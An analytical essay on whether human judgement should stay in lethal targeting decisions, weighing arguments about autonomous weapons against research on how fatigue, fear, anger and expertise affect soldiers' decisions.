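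But newer systems may have weakened another part of the argument. Specifying judgement in advance used to mean listing conditions and responses, which was hopeless for varied situations. A general model can take an instruction in ordinary language, such as "leave standing any bridge the town will need this winter", and try to apply it to bridges that nobody listed. If it can do this reliably, many tasks that needed a fresh human judgement each time will need only one, made in advance. The range of judgements that people can specify in advance has probably grown most in intelligence and planning, and least in choosing what a war is for, because a lack of computing was never the obstacle there.

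Testing is needed to show whether models can do it reliably against an enemy who is trying to fool them. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) suggests asking whether a system makes the battlefield easier to understand, whether it supports sound reasoning under uncertainty, and whether decisions improve through feedback and learning. A staff could have a system that writes excellent plans and still meet none of these criteria.

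### Reading intent at close range

Soldiers who defend human judgement usually mean something closer to perception than to setting payoffs. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They were twenty hours into a firefight that would last twenty-seven, had taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. The shots went to the wrong location and two Rangers were hurt, one with a gunshot wound and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

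Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, concludes that it would be a mistake to let a machine make the call he got wrong. He accepts that lethal autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, in the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter and sensors can tell things apart. In a ruined city, though, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window could be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. He argues that soldiers infer intent from context and behaviour, while software compares pixels with learned patterns. He doesn't expect more data or computing power to change this.

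Ramos's own error is odd evidence for this. He was an experienced leader with elite troops, air support and good communications, yet he misread the situation in the kind of fighting where he says people are indispensable. Someone who holds the weak-link view could use the same story to argue the opposite. Ramos concedes that the outcome might have been different if AI systems had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions.

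The story also shows the risk of relying on agreement between sources. If three sources are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong once in a thousand times. If the snipers and gunners knew about the intercepts and were looking for an approaching enemy, their reports were hardly independent, and the chance that all three were wrong was nearer to one in ten. A machine that treated the three reports as independent would have made the same mistake with more apparent confidence. Ramos doesn't say whether his men knew about the intercepts, so this is only a possible explanation for the error. It supports using a system that looks for shared sources of error, which a human commander could run.

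Ramos did not know where his own people were relative to the target. Insight into an enemy's mind would not have told him, but devices that track friendly positions might have. The episode is therefore little evidence about whether people read intent better than machines. His examples of the child and the window show that reading intent is hard, but people fail at hard tasks too. Comparing people with machines would require the side-by-side tests that Trabucco and Heller propose.

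Ramos and Heller agree more than their conclusions suggest, since Heller now also expects more of machines at sea and in the air than in dense cities. Heller would use a machine that someday passed the test in a city street, but Ramos thinks no machine can pass it.

### A supply of judgement that runs out

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, borrow Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom to argue that a soldier can have an ability that software lacks. A person with practical wisdom notices what matters in a situation and responds to it without working through a rule, and can be stopped by something he wasn't looking for. They think nobody can write this ability down as a procedure. If anyone could, they argue, engineers would probably have put it into the software already.

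The argument is weak where it assumes that if nobody can write down how this judgement works, no machine can have it. Software learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing down the rules, much as a recruit learns to read a street by patrolling it with people who can. Wood and Rebera themselves define opaque systems as ones whose users or even developers cannot see how they get from input to output, and they say that such systems form their own models of patterns in the data. Machines can therefore learn at least some skills that nobody has written down, but it remains to be shown that they can learn to judge when to use force.

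Their more useful idea is that judgement is a resource that fatigue, overload and emotional stress deplete. They can therefore accept much of the weak-link view of tired people without giving machines control of the war. They would leave an opaque system switched off by default. A commander should consider using one when she expects to run out of judgement before the important decisions are over, and when transparent software or capable subordinates cannot reduce her load enough to prevent this.

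They imagine a commander who faces an enemy mobilising on a large scale. She can handle the present threat but not a second front or sabotage in her rear. She might let software sort surveillance data, launch interceptors when preset conditions are met, or run the whole targeting cycle, but only against incoming missiles and drones. She would keep the choices that most need a person. They also suggest a simpler remedy, observing that "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision".

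The scheme requires the commander to know herself very well. Exhaustion may also impair her ability to notice it, in which case she would delegate too late. Wood and Rebera answer that superiors should watch for this and take decisions away from people who are unfit to make them, though the superiors may be just as tired.

They also say that a commander who has delegated should use up almost all her capacity for judgement by the end of the day, since otherwise she delegated more than she needed to. This is meant to stop her skills from withering. It would be reckless in war, because she would have almost none left if an enemy attacked that evening. Commanders should keep some judgement in reserve for the unexpected, as armies do with troops.

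### Mercy and refusal

A soldier can refuse to kill, even if he judges no better than a machine. On 16 March 1968 Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw American soldiers killing villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. He landed between the soldiers and a group of civilians, told his crew to open fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the civilians flown out. His reports helped to end the killing, but by then the soldiers had murdered several hundred people. A few soldiers had refused to shoot, but this did not stop the others.

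Whole armies can also refuse to use force. On 31 January 2011, with crowds demanding that President Hosni Mubarak resign, the Egyptian army announced that it would not use force against the people, and he resigned eleven days later. Accounts differ on whether Mubarak ever ordered the army to fire, and the generals had their own interests in letting him fall. That October, soldiers killed more than twenty protesters outside the state television building in Cairo. Calculation explains the army's restraint in January better than compassion does, but the generals may have held back partly because they doubted that conscripts would shoot.

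Heller thinks anger and stress do far more harm in war than compassion does good. He points out that the law never requires a soldier to spare an enemy he may lawfully attack, and that compassion cannot prevent a mistaken killing. A bombardier at 25,000 feet rarely has occasion for compassion. He reports that about 90 per cent of soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy in combat. He also cites a list of twenty places where people were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and concludes that soldiers are far more likely to carry out an illegal order than to disobey it.

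His figures cannot establish that conclusion, though it may be right, because a massacre leaves bodies and sometimes a court case, while a soldier's decision not to shoot usually goes unrecorded. The list also mixes killings in anger, which a machine might have avoided, with massacres ordered by governments, like the one at Katyn. An obedient machine would not prevent an ordered massacre and would remove the chance that someone refuses to take part.

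Heller replies that a weapon with the law built in, as in Arkin's design, would always refuse unlawful orders, which soldiers do not. But only a few people control its settings. If each person whose help an unlawful order requires has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is 87 per cent among 100 soldiers but only 4 per cent among two technicians. The figure for soldiers overstates the protection they provide, because they influence each other and one refusal seldom stops an order from being carried out. Even so, refusals are a greater risk to a ruler who needs thousands of people to cooperate than to one who needs only two.

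Mercy towards an enemy soldier is different, because killing him would be legal. Heller discusses a case that the philosopher Michael Walzer made well known. At Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had forgotten that he was exposed. After some debate, they frightened him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German may have gone on to execute prisoners. He may equally have surrendered the next day, and the British could not have known either way.

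Wood and Rebera use such cases to argue that a targeting system can correctly identify a lawful target and still miss a reason to hold fire. That seems right, but it is only a modest point in favour of human judgement, because an army could not keep fighting if it spared every enemy who looked harmless.

### Someone to answer for it

The last argument for human judgement is that only a person can take responsibility for a decision, as Ramos did when he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful executions, thought a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it were more accurate than people. He wanted a human being to decide afresh each time. Human Rights Watch adds that there may be nobody to punish when an autonomous weapon does something that would be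 a war crime if a soldier had done it intentionally.

Heller replies to Heyns that the machine doesn't decide anything. It follows targeting rules that people have given it, so when it kills, "a human has decided to kill". That human is whoever chose which kinds of people and objects it would attack. Heller argues that attacking a class of targets is not new. The Mark 46 torpedo, which NATO navies have used since the 1960s, hunts for any submarine in range after a helicopter drops it. Infantry fire into areas where they believe the enemy is, without aiming at a particular person.

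This argument refutes the idea that the weapon is a rogue agent. It is less successful against Heyns, who objects that nobody considered the particular victim. A parliament that sets the penalty for murder has made a decision about murderers, but it has not convicted anyone. The torpedo is also an easy case, because almost anything that sounds like an enemy submarine is one. A general rule leaves far more undecided when a weapon searches for "armed men" in a town where shepherds, policemen and wedding guests may carry guns, and the person who wrote the rule may never have considered some of these cases.

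Heller's main point about punishment is that the gap in criminal responsibility already exists. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or, under some rules, recklessness. A soldier who kills a child because he honestly mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade has committed no war crime, even if his mistake was grossly negligent. So the right comparison is how often soldiers and machines cause deaths for which no one is criminally responsible. Several people are also involved in developing and using each weapon, and one of them may be guilty when the others are not. If a weapon misidentifies police uniforms as military ones, a programmer who tested it and knew about the flaw could be convicted even if the officer who launched it did not know.

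The programmer in that example knew what the software would do. With the opaque systems that Wood and Rebera describe, the programmer may be as surprised as the officer, because nobody can predict which uniforms the software will confuse. Heller replies that an operator could hardly plead ignorance after the first such incident. But except under its special rules for commanders, the Statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge, and knowing that a weapon might go wrong again falls short of knowing that it will. Opacity could therefore widen the gap, though how much depends on how often the weapons fail.

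Criminal trials are also a small part of what armies do after a mistake. A commander can relieve an officer, retrain a platoon or ask a sergeant what he saw. If an autonomous weapon made the mistake, the army can inspect the logs, which may be more reliable than the sergeant's account, withdraw the software and discipline whoever approved it. As Wood and Rebera argue, handing a task to a machine may redistribute responsibility but never eliminates it. Somebody still has to name the person who will answer for each kind of failure before the weapon is launched.

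### If the machine were perfect

If a weapon never mistook a civilian for a fighter and never misread a gesture, Ramos's case for human judgement in close combat would fail, because it rests on the machine being the worse judge. Most of the worry about unpunished accidents would also disappear. Governments would still have to decide what to fight for and what losses to accept, because knowing the consequences perfectly does not settle which are preferable. This is a reason for people to make those decisions, but not for a person to decide each shot.

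The argument from refusal would get stronger as machines became more competent. A weapon that always hits the person it was told to hit would suit a government that wants to kill its opponents, and the government would not have to persuade an army to kill them. Heller's comparison of error rates between soldiers and machines doesn't answer this objection.

Heyns's objection would still apply, because it isn't about errors. Some who share it hold that killing with such a weapon treats the victim as an object. Heller observes that bombing from high altitude treats people in much the same way, and that drone crews have often struck groups of men whose names they didn't know. Several of the pilots and crews he cites were flippant about killing, and one compared it to squashing an ant, so having a human at the controls doesn't guarantee that anyone grasps the gravity of the act. A critic of such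 weapons can consistently answer that those strikes were wrong too.

Heller admits that nobody can refute a position of this kind, only accept or reject its premises. He prefers to ask what harm it would do. He quotes three philosophers, all critics of autonomous weapons, who imagine a conflict in which using the weapons would cut civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000. They concede that saving those lives might well outweigh the machine's failure to act for the right reasons. Anyone who would still reject the weapons is accepting 9,000 more deaths so that a human makes each decision. Far more people would probably reject them if they only cut deaths from 1,000 to 990.

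## How fatigue, stress and fear affect soldiers' decisions

The recruit in Heller's toy-gun scenario had been awake for 36 hours. Researchers have kept real soldiers awake for much longer, tired them with dull computer tasks, frightened them, and surveyed them at war. The results are less uniform than the weak-link view suggests. Some abilities hold up after days without sleep, and many of the tests did not measure whether soldiers shot the wrong person.

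### Sleep loss and attention

In the 1970s the British army ran a trial called Early Call I on the moors of northern England. Haslam's *The Military Performance of Soldiers in Continuous Operations* describes how three platoons of the Parachute Regiment, 68 men in all, were to dig and defend positions for nine days. One platoon had three hours' sleep in every 24, another had an hour and a half, and the third had none. All three had six hours a night in control periods before and after.

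Thirty-six of the men took regular shooting tests. In one, they fired groups of five shots at a small fixed mark at their own pace. However little they slept, the average size of their best group stayed between 2 and 2.75 inches. In the other, they watched a range for 20 minutes while nine targets appeared for five seconds each, after gaps of ten seconds to seven minutes. All three platoons hit significantly fewer of these targets when short of sleep. Their eyesight had not changed, but the men said afterwards that their eyes had wandered from the places where targets appeared. Haslam concluded that the men's attention had deteriorated but their shooting skill had not.

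In *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*, the US Army researchers Belenky, Penetar and colleagues describe a more extreme case of the same contrast. They report that a soldier who has not slept for 90 hours can still put a tight cluster of shots into a fixed target, but when targets pop up at random times and places, his performance falls below 10 per cent of his rested level.

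They also put the decline in useful mental work at 25 per cent for every 24 hours awake, and Heller cites a similar figure as evidence that exhaustion leads to unlawful killing. But the 25 per cent refers to throughput, which is speed multiplied by accuracy, and people who lack sleep usually slow down to stay accurate. Suppose a rested clerk decodes 40 messages an hour and gets 38 right. If he slows to 30 an hour with the same accuracy, his throughput falls by a quarter but his error rate doesn't change. An officer checking tomorrow's targets can slow down in this way, but a sentry who has five seconds to decide can't, so he is more likely to make mistakes.

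Haslam's vigilance test also included no one the men should have spared. A soldier who overlooks an enemy endangers his own side but does not violate the law of war.

The platoons differed in more than sleep. Observers thought the platoon with no sleep had stopped being effective by the third day, and it had left the trial by the fourth. But its commander had also left early, it was raining heavily, and the men had worked out that they had just passed 100 hours awake. On the written tests, the platoon with an hour and a half of sleep tended to do slightly better than the one with three hours, which Haslam attributed to motivation. Those tests probably exaggerate the effect of sleep loss, because the men took them in the early hours of the morning during the trial and in the daytime during the control periods.

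### Losing track of the situation

A fire-direction centre is a five-person team that turns a forward observer's report of a target into a range, bearing, elevation and charge for the guns. The team also plots each target on a map and checks that the target isn't a school or a hospital. Banderet, Stokes and colleagues tested such teams in *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat*, and Belenky and colleagues describe how teams from the 82nd Airborne Division performed during 36 hours of simulated operations.

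The team's calculations stayed accurate throughout the simulation, but after about 24 hours the team stopped updating the map and put off the calculations for targets planned in advance. Early on, when the researchers requested fire on a hospital, the team saw on the map what the target was and questioned the request. Later, with no current map, it fired without hesitation. When two urgent requests and a planned target came in together, the team had to work out all three at once because it had put off the planned one, and it fired late or not at all.

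These teams put hospital patients at risk by dropping a task that produced nothing immediately useful, not by deciding to shell a hospital. Software can now do the arithmetic, which the tired teams did well anyway. It can also compare each request with a list of protected sites and stop the mission until an officer has looked at it. That would fix the failure and leave the decision with a person, although someone who might be just as tired would have to keep the list current.

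Belenky thought he saw the same failure when he debriefed crews after a friendly-fire incident in the 1991 Gulf War. The American crews had had only broken sleep for more than 48 hours when, at about one in the morning, an Iraqi column ran into their line of six Bradley fighting vehicles. During the fight, crews on the right destroyed two Bradleys at the left end of their own line, though the men inside escaped unhurt. The crews on the right had aimed well and followed the rule that "if it's in front of us it dies", but they no longer knew which way the front was. A surprise encounter at night among burning vehicles might have confused even rested crews, and nobody had measured how much these crews had slept. The incident therefore illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

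Belenky and colleagues also found that in 14-day exercises at the Army's National Training Center in California, soldiers in squads and vehicle crews averaged between seven and eight hours of sleep a night, while those at battalion and brigade level averaged little more than four. The junior soldiers improved as the exercise went on, and their seniors got worse. Many decisions about artillery and air strikes go through headquarters, so a rule that a person must approve each attack may leave the approval to one of the most tired people in the force. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Students at the Army's Ranger School, who train as light infantry, averaged 3.2 hours a night in one study and 3.6 in another, and some of them could march and answer a challenge but had difficulty grasping their situation.

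### Failing to hold fire

Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017), in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, counted the shots that soldiers should not have taken. Twenty American infantrymen fired live rounds on two days, after being asked to sleep at least seven hours. On one day, they first spent 49 minutes at a computer, pressing a button for every digit from 1 to 9 except 3. On the other, they first watched a documentary about trains for 49 minutes. Silhouettes then popped up for 0.6 seconds at 25, 50 or 100 metres. The soldier was to shoot if two white lines on the silhouette formed a T, and to hold fire if one line was tilted. Soldiers were supposed to shoot at four out of five silhouettes.

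The rate of wrongful shots was 32 per cent after the film and 48 per cent after the computer task. The soldiers aimed equally well on both days, took the same time to fire, and missed about the same share of the targets they should have shot at.

Heller seems to count Head's experiment twice. He cites one study in which 49 minutes of demanding work made soldiers 16 per cent more likely to shoot wrongly, and then cites Head's as a separate study in which the error rate "more than doubled". Head's error rate rose from 32 to 48 per cent, a difference of 16 percentage points, which matches the figure Heller gives for the first study. The rise is also an increase of half, so the rate did not double.

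Head and colleagues explain the errors as a failure to stop a movement that has become routine. Someone who fires at four silhouettes out of five gets into a rhythm, and breaking it takes attention, which tired people have less of. In such tasks, people are often fully aware of the no-shoot sign and fire anyway. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Soldiers who fired faster made more wrongful shots after the computer task (a correlation of about −0.6), but the link was weaker after the film (−0.31). With only twenty men, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

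Signal detection theory, a common way to analyse such tasks, separates how readily a person fires from how well his firing distinguishes targets from non-targets. If *H* is the share of real targets he fires at and *F* the share of non-targets he fires at, the second quantity is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. A rough calculation from Head's averages gives a *d′* of 2.0 after the film and 1.5 after the computer task. A soldier at 1.5 who wanted to keep his wrongful shots down to 32 per cent would have to let about 15 per cent of the real targets go, instead of 6 per cent. Telling tired soldiers to be more careful may therefore protect bystanders, but it leaves more enemies free to shoot first.

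The effect may not be the same size on a real street. The computer task and the shooting task both required people to respond to almost everything and occasionally stop, and Head and colleagues think this similarity probably enlarged the effect. A soldier has less chance to get into a rhythm of firing where most people are harmless. The twenty participants were also unusually good shots. About two-thirds had qualified as experts, but only 7 per cent of the 2,000 soldiers in an Army study cited by Heller reached that level in a simulation closer to combat. *Elites Do Not Deplete* (2021) reported that mental exertion had no effect on elite shooters' later shooting, so the effect may depend a good deal on who is shooting.

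None of the experiments on soldiers in this section, including Head's, tested a machine. A camera and a simple program would probably have done very well on Head's test, since they would only need to read the angle of a white line, but that would be little evidence about autonomous weapons. The researchers made the sign simple to study the act of holding fire, which is easy for a machine. A machine's difficulty is in working out whom to spare. A fair comparison would need a task that is difficult for both soldiers and machines.

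### Fear

Fear, unlike fatigue, gives soldiers a motive to shoot early. Heller describes a 2012 experiment by Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, in which police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were trying to surrender. When the researchers made them anxious, the officers' error rate almost doubled, to nearly 20 per cent, and they shot about one in five surrendering suspects. In a 2018 study by Katherine Gamble and colleagues, infantry on a realistic shooting course fired at more targets, whether friend or foe, when under high stress. The researchers attributed this to self-preservation.

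If fear makes people fire more at both friends and enemies, they may still be able to tell the two apart but need less evidence before they shoot. That fits Arkin's claim that a robot with no instinct for self-preservation could wait for more evidence before shooting. The cheaper remedy of armour or distance might also help, because it gives a soldier less reason to be afraid.

Heller also reports a 2014 study by Nicky Nibbeling and colleagues in which anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 per cent. This finding is harder to connect with the legal question, because poor aim makes a soldier more likely to hit a bystander near his target but also more likely to miss a person he should never have aimed at.

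Harris Lieberman and colleagues exposed Army Rangers and Navy SEALs in mock combat to several strains at once, including lack of sleep, extreme weather, hard exertion and verbal abuse. They measured vigilance, reaction time, reasoning and short-term memory, and Heller quotes their conclusion that the deficits were greater than those from alcohol or sedatives. *Soldiers "Drunk" with Fatigue* (2003), a press summary of US Army research on special forces, says that the SEALs slept for one hour in 73 on duty, and that their average errors on a quick-decision test rose from one or two to more than 15. Combining the strains is realistic, but it makes it impossible to tell how much of the damage a night's sleep would have undone.

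The participants in all these experiments knew that nobody was trying to kill them. Real danger might make the effects larger, but a soldier in a real street also knows that a wrong shot will kill someone, which may make him more careful than a man firing at a silhouette. According to Washington State University's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, reproducing in a laboratory the circumstances that lead to severe lapses of judgement is "a long-standing conundrum".

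### Orders and moral reasoning

Heller reports that in a 2001 Norwegian study by Rolf Larsen, 59 per cent of military cadets who had gone almost without sleep were willing to follow an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. He cites this as an example of the effects of exhaustion but gives no figure for rested cadets, so readers cannot tell how much of the 59 per cent was due to exhaustion. Rested people also obey terrible orders, as in Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment of the 1960s, where 65 per cent of ordinary American volunteers went on giving what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because a man in a laboratory coat told them to.

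In *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, Olsen, Pallesen and Eid had 71 Norwegian officer cadets judge five moral dilemmas, both when rested and after days of short sleep. They found that lack of sleep severely impaired the cadets' ability to reason from general principles. According to *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, the cadets had slept only two and a half hours a night for five days. That paper studied a much milder schedule of night work and found a similar but considerably smaller change.

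The cadets whose reasoning was best when rested also showed the largest drop when they were tired. Some of this drop may be a statistical effect, because a group chosen for high scores on one day will usually score lower on another.

It is also unclear whether the change matters much for the law of war. In the night-work study, participants relied less on principles and more on existing norms. A tired officer who follows the norm against shelling hospitals will do the right thing, provided he knows the target is a hospital. The danger is that he will follow the norm of obeying orders when the order is criminal, and a written dilemma can't show which norm a cadet would follow in combat. Other results are mixed. *Battlefield ethics training* cites studies in which sleep-deprived people were worse at recognising moral issues, and one in which they took longer to decide but decided no worse.

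### Anger and stereotypes

In 2006 a US Army mental health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. Its report, usually called MHAT IV, found that only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants as those with low levels, and the survey found a similar difference for heavy exposure to combat.

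These answers came from troops at war and probably understate the mistreatment, since some people won't admit to it even anonymously. But the survey can't show that anger caused the mistreatment, because a soldier who has been in many firefights has more reasons to be angry and also meets more civilians in tense situations.

The mistreatment in the survey also differs from the errors in the shooting experiments. A soldier who kicks a non-combatant usually knows the person is a non-combatant, so better recognition wouldn't stop him. A machine would not kick anyone out of anger, but much of this mistreatment happens during house searches and at checkpoints, where troops question and detain people. Soldiers would still do that work if autonomous weapons were introduced. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that anger endangers civilians than that autonomous weapons would protect them.

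Stereotypes can cause mistakes even when people aren't angry. In a 2010 experiment by Kevin Fleming and colleagues, 37 cadets at Norwich University, a military college in Vermont, had to decide quickly whether a picture showed a gun. After a glimpse of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress, they recognised guns faster and more accurately, but they also mistook tools for guns more often. Heller describes a related experiment in which students held either a gun or a ball while judging what men in pictures were carrying. Students holding a gun were more likely to think the men were carrying guns.

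The cadets and students made these errors in the safety of a laboratory, so the errors don't depend on exhaustion or mortal fear. An unarmed operator at a screen might avoid the second error, but not the first. Software can also acquire the first if most of the men in robes in its training pictures are carrying rifles.

### Sleep, caffeine and training

Belenky and colleagues say that soldiers and units can keep performing indefinitely if they get enough unbroken sleep. They cite a computer model of an artillery company whose members slept four, five, six or seven hours a night. Gunners who slept four hours had 20 hours a day in which to work, against 17 for those who slept seven, and for the first two or three days they put more rounds on target. By the third day in the model, their hourly output had dropped more than 15 per cent below that of the seven-hour sleepers, so they achieved less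 in a day despite working longer, and their output kept falling. A commander who expects the battle to end the next day therefore has a reason to keep everyone awake, and he may make the same wrong prediction every day for a week. The model counts accurate rounds, but does not distinguish between shelling a legitimate target and shelling a hospital.

Where people sleep matters as well. Commanders who took the researchers' advice and slept for four hours often complained that they felt no better, and most of them had lain down in a corner of the operations centre, among radios and people talking. In a laboratory experiment, a tone every two or three minutes removed the benefit of sleep even when the only sign of waking was a change in the brain's electrical activity. Giving commanders a quiet tent to sleep in is a remedy that costs far less than a new weapon.

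A commander can sleep only if a deputy can take over. A headquarters can usually arrange that, but a platoon under attack can't let half its men sleep. The evidence on how long people need to recover is thin. Two of Haslam's paratroopers slept for about 17 and 12 hours after the trial, and by the second night their sleep looked nearly normal. The Norwegian defence research institute FFI, which has followed cadets through the military academy's combat course since the early 1970s, says that normal sleep takes about a week to return. After an ordeal like that, one night away from the fighting would probably not be enough.

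When sleep is impossible, caffeine helps with some tasks. Head and colleagues describe a double-blind experiment in which participants took either caffeine or a placebo and had to tell friends from enemies during three hours of simulated sentry duty. Those who took caffeine made fewer identification errors as the watch went on. This is direct evidence on the kind of error that matters here, but three hours on watch is very different from three days without sleep. The result doesn't show that caffeine would get an exhausted artillery team to start updating its map again. Caffeine also makes it harder to sleep afterwards.

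There is some evidence that training reduces mistreatment. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* reports that mid-deployment ethics training, in which leaders discussed short cases with their soldiers, reduced self-reported unethical behaviour and gave soldiers a clearer understanding of how to treat non-combatants. The true improvement could be smaller, because soldiers may be less willing to admit unethical behaviour just after such training. The paper also describes the effectiveness of scenario-based training for ethical decisions as under-researched. Some soldiers suggested that a modified version of Head's shooting task would be a good drill for holding fire. This seems worth trying, since the errors in that task look like a habit that a different habit might counteract.

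Heller is pessimistic about removing biases, which affect rested people too. Besides the US and Canadian findings described earlier, he cites evidence that urging people to take more care has little or no effect and that telling soldiers to suppress an emotion can strengthen it. Training in statistics has improved performance on simple tasks, and people decide somewhat better when they know they will have to answer for the result, but neither has removed bias in anything as complicated as targeting. Errors caused by fatigue can still be reduced by letting soldiers sleep, which doesn't require teaching them a new way of thinking.

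Changes in equipment may also reduce some biases. Heller describes experiments in which operators of the Army's Patriot air-defence missiles judged aircraft from a series of cues. The same cues led to different decisions depending on their order, and misleading information did more harm when it came early. The effect might be weaker if a display showed operators the whole track again before they decided, and the Army could test this with the same scenarios.

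Armies have known about most of the remedies for fatigue for decades but haven't applied them consistently. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that service members commonly slept six hours a night or less, and that the Pentagon's efforts to deal with fatigue were fragmented, with nobody clearly in charge. This gives Heller a reasonable answer to those who would rather improve soldiers' performance than automate their decisions. If armies don't let soldiers sleep enough in peacetime, the realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon in war is a tired soldier. But an army that neglects sleep may well also neglect the dull, easily postponed work that autonomous weapons depend on, such as updating their maps and lists of protected sites.

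## Expert judgement compared with rules and machines

Sleep cures fatigue, but a rested officer with twenty years' service may still not decide better than a formula or a machine. Psychologists have studied expert judgement in two traditions that seem to contradict each other. Some watched experts at work and came to admire their quick judgements. Others compared experts' forecasts with simple statistics and found that the experts usually did no better and often did worse.

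### How experienced officers decide

The psychologist Gary Klein began by studying the commanders of fire crews. *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* (Klein, 1997) describes how he and his colleagues examined more than 30 difficult incidents, in which the commanders made over 80 per cent of their decisions in less than a minute. The researchers expected the commanders to choose between at least two options, but the commanders reported that they had not compared options at all.

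Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model:

1. The commander recognises the situation as one of a familiar type. With the recognition come expectations about what will happen next, a sense of which cues matter, a realistic goal and a usual response.
2. If something doesn't fit, he tries to work out what is going on, either by matching its features to other types he knows or by building a story that would explain them.
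3. He imagines carrying out the usual response in this particular place.
4. If it works in his imagination, he does it. If he sees a flaw, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't repair it, he moves on to the next most typical response and imagines that.

A fire commander looking at a burning house might think of sending a crew up the stairs, picture the stairs giving way, and put a ladder to the window instead. He is looking for the first plan that will work, which may not be the best one. In the easiest cases, he acts without picturing the outcome first.

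Klein reports that George Kaempf and colleagues found much the same among the captains and tactical action officers of Aegis cruisers, which defend a fleet against aircraft and missiles. They asked the officers about incidents, most of them real encounters with possibly hostile forces. In the 103 instances where officers had to work out what was happening, they matched features to a known type in 87 per cent and built a story in 12 per cent. One such story was that an unidentified aircraft was flying erratically because it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier. In 78 decisions about what to do, the officers took a course of action without deliberately evaluating it 78 per cent of the time, imagined it first 18 per cent of the time, and compared options only 4 per cent of the time.

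The interviews took place after the event, and an officer may forget an option that he considered for two seconds and dropped. The percentages also describe how officers decide without measuring whether their decisions were good. Klein and his colleagues tested the quality of decisions in chess, where grandmasters can assess each move. Sixteen skilled players thought aloud about four positions each. In 41 of the 64 cases, the first move a player mentioned was one that grandmasters considered playable. Picking legal moves at random would have produced a playable move in about ten cases. In an earlier experiment, chess experts blundered on 8 per cent of moves at normal tournament speed and 7 per cent at about six seconds a move, while the rate for weaker players rose from 11 per cent to 25 per cent. Experience therefore seems to protect people against time pressure, at least in a game where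 both players can see every piece.

The US Navy began a research programme on decisions under stress after the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), a paper from that programme, described experienced operations-room teams in simulations of crowded coastal waters. The officers matched patterns, as Klein's model predicts, but they also confused one aircraft's number with another's, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, and sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later.

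Morrison and his colleagues built a prototype display to relieve the officers' memory, and deliberately left the decisions to the officers. Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with the display and two without. They spent less time asking one another what was going on when they had it, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. There were few teams and the threats were simulated, and more defensive action is an improvement only if it is aimed at the right aircraft. Still, many of the errors were failures of memory, and a display can keep information such as an aircraft's height in view while officers decide whether to shoot.

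Making experts more methodical may not help. Klein cites an experiment in which experienced naval officers did worse after being trained to review every item of evidence systematically than when they looked only at what they needed, in any order.

### When a formula does better

The rival tradition goes back to Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing human forecasts with simple statistical models. Most of the forecasters were clinical psychologists, predicting things like students' grades or whether a patient would become violent. The models used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

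Daniel Kahneman, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, read Meehl's book while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein write that after watching a candidate in field tests and interviewing him, Kahneman felt sure he could tell how the man would do in training and eventually in combat. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

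*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies, most of them from psychology and medicine. Formulas predicted better than experts in 63 studies, experts predicted better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Grove and Meehl wrote in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the mechanical method is "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the human one. The formula did at least as well as the expert in 128 of the 136 studies, but about half of those were ties.

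A formula that only matches expert judgement is still useful, because it takes almost no effort to run. But someone has to collect the information it uses. Kuncel (2013) observed that people are effective at collecting information and less effective at combining it into a final decision. This suggests that a scout should report what he sees, and that headquarters should use a rule to combine his report with the others.

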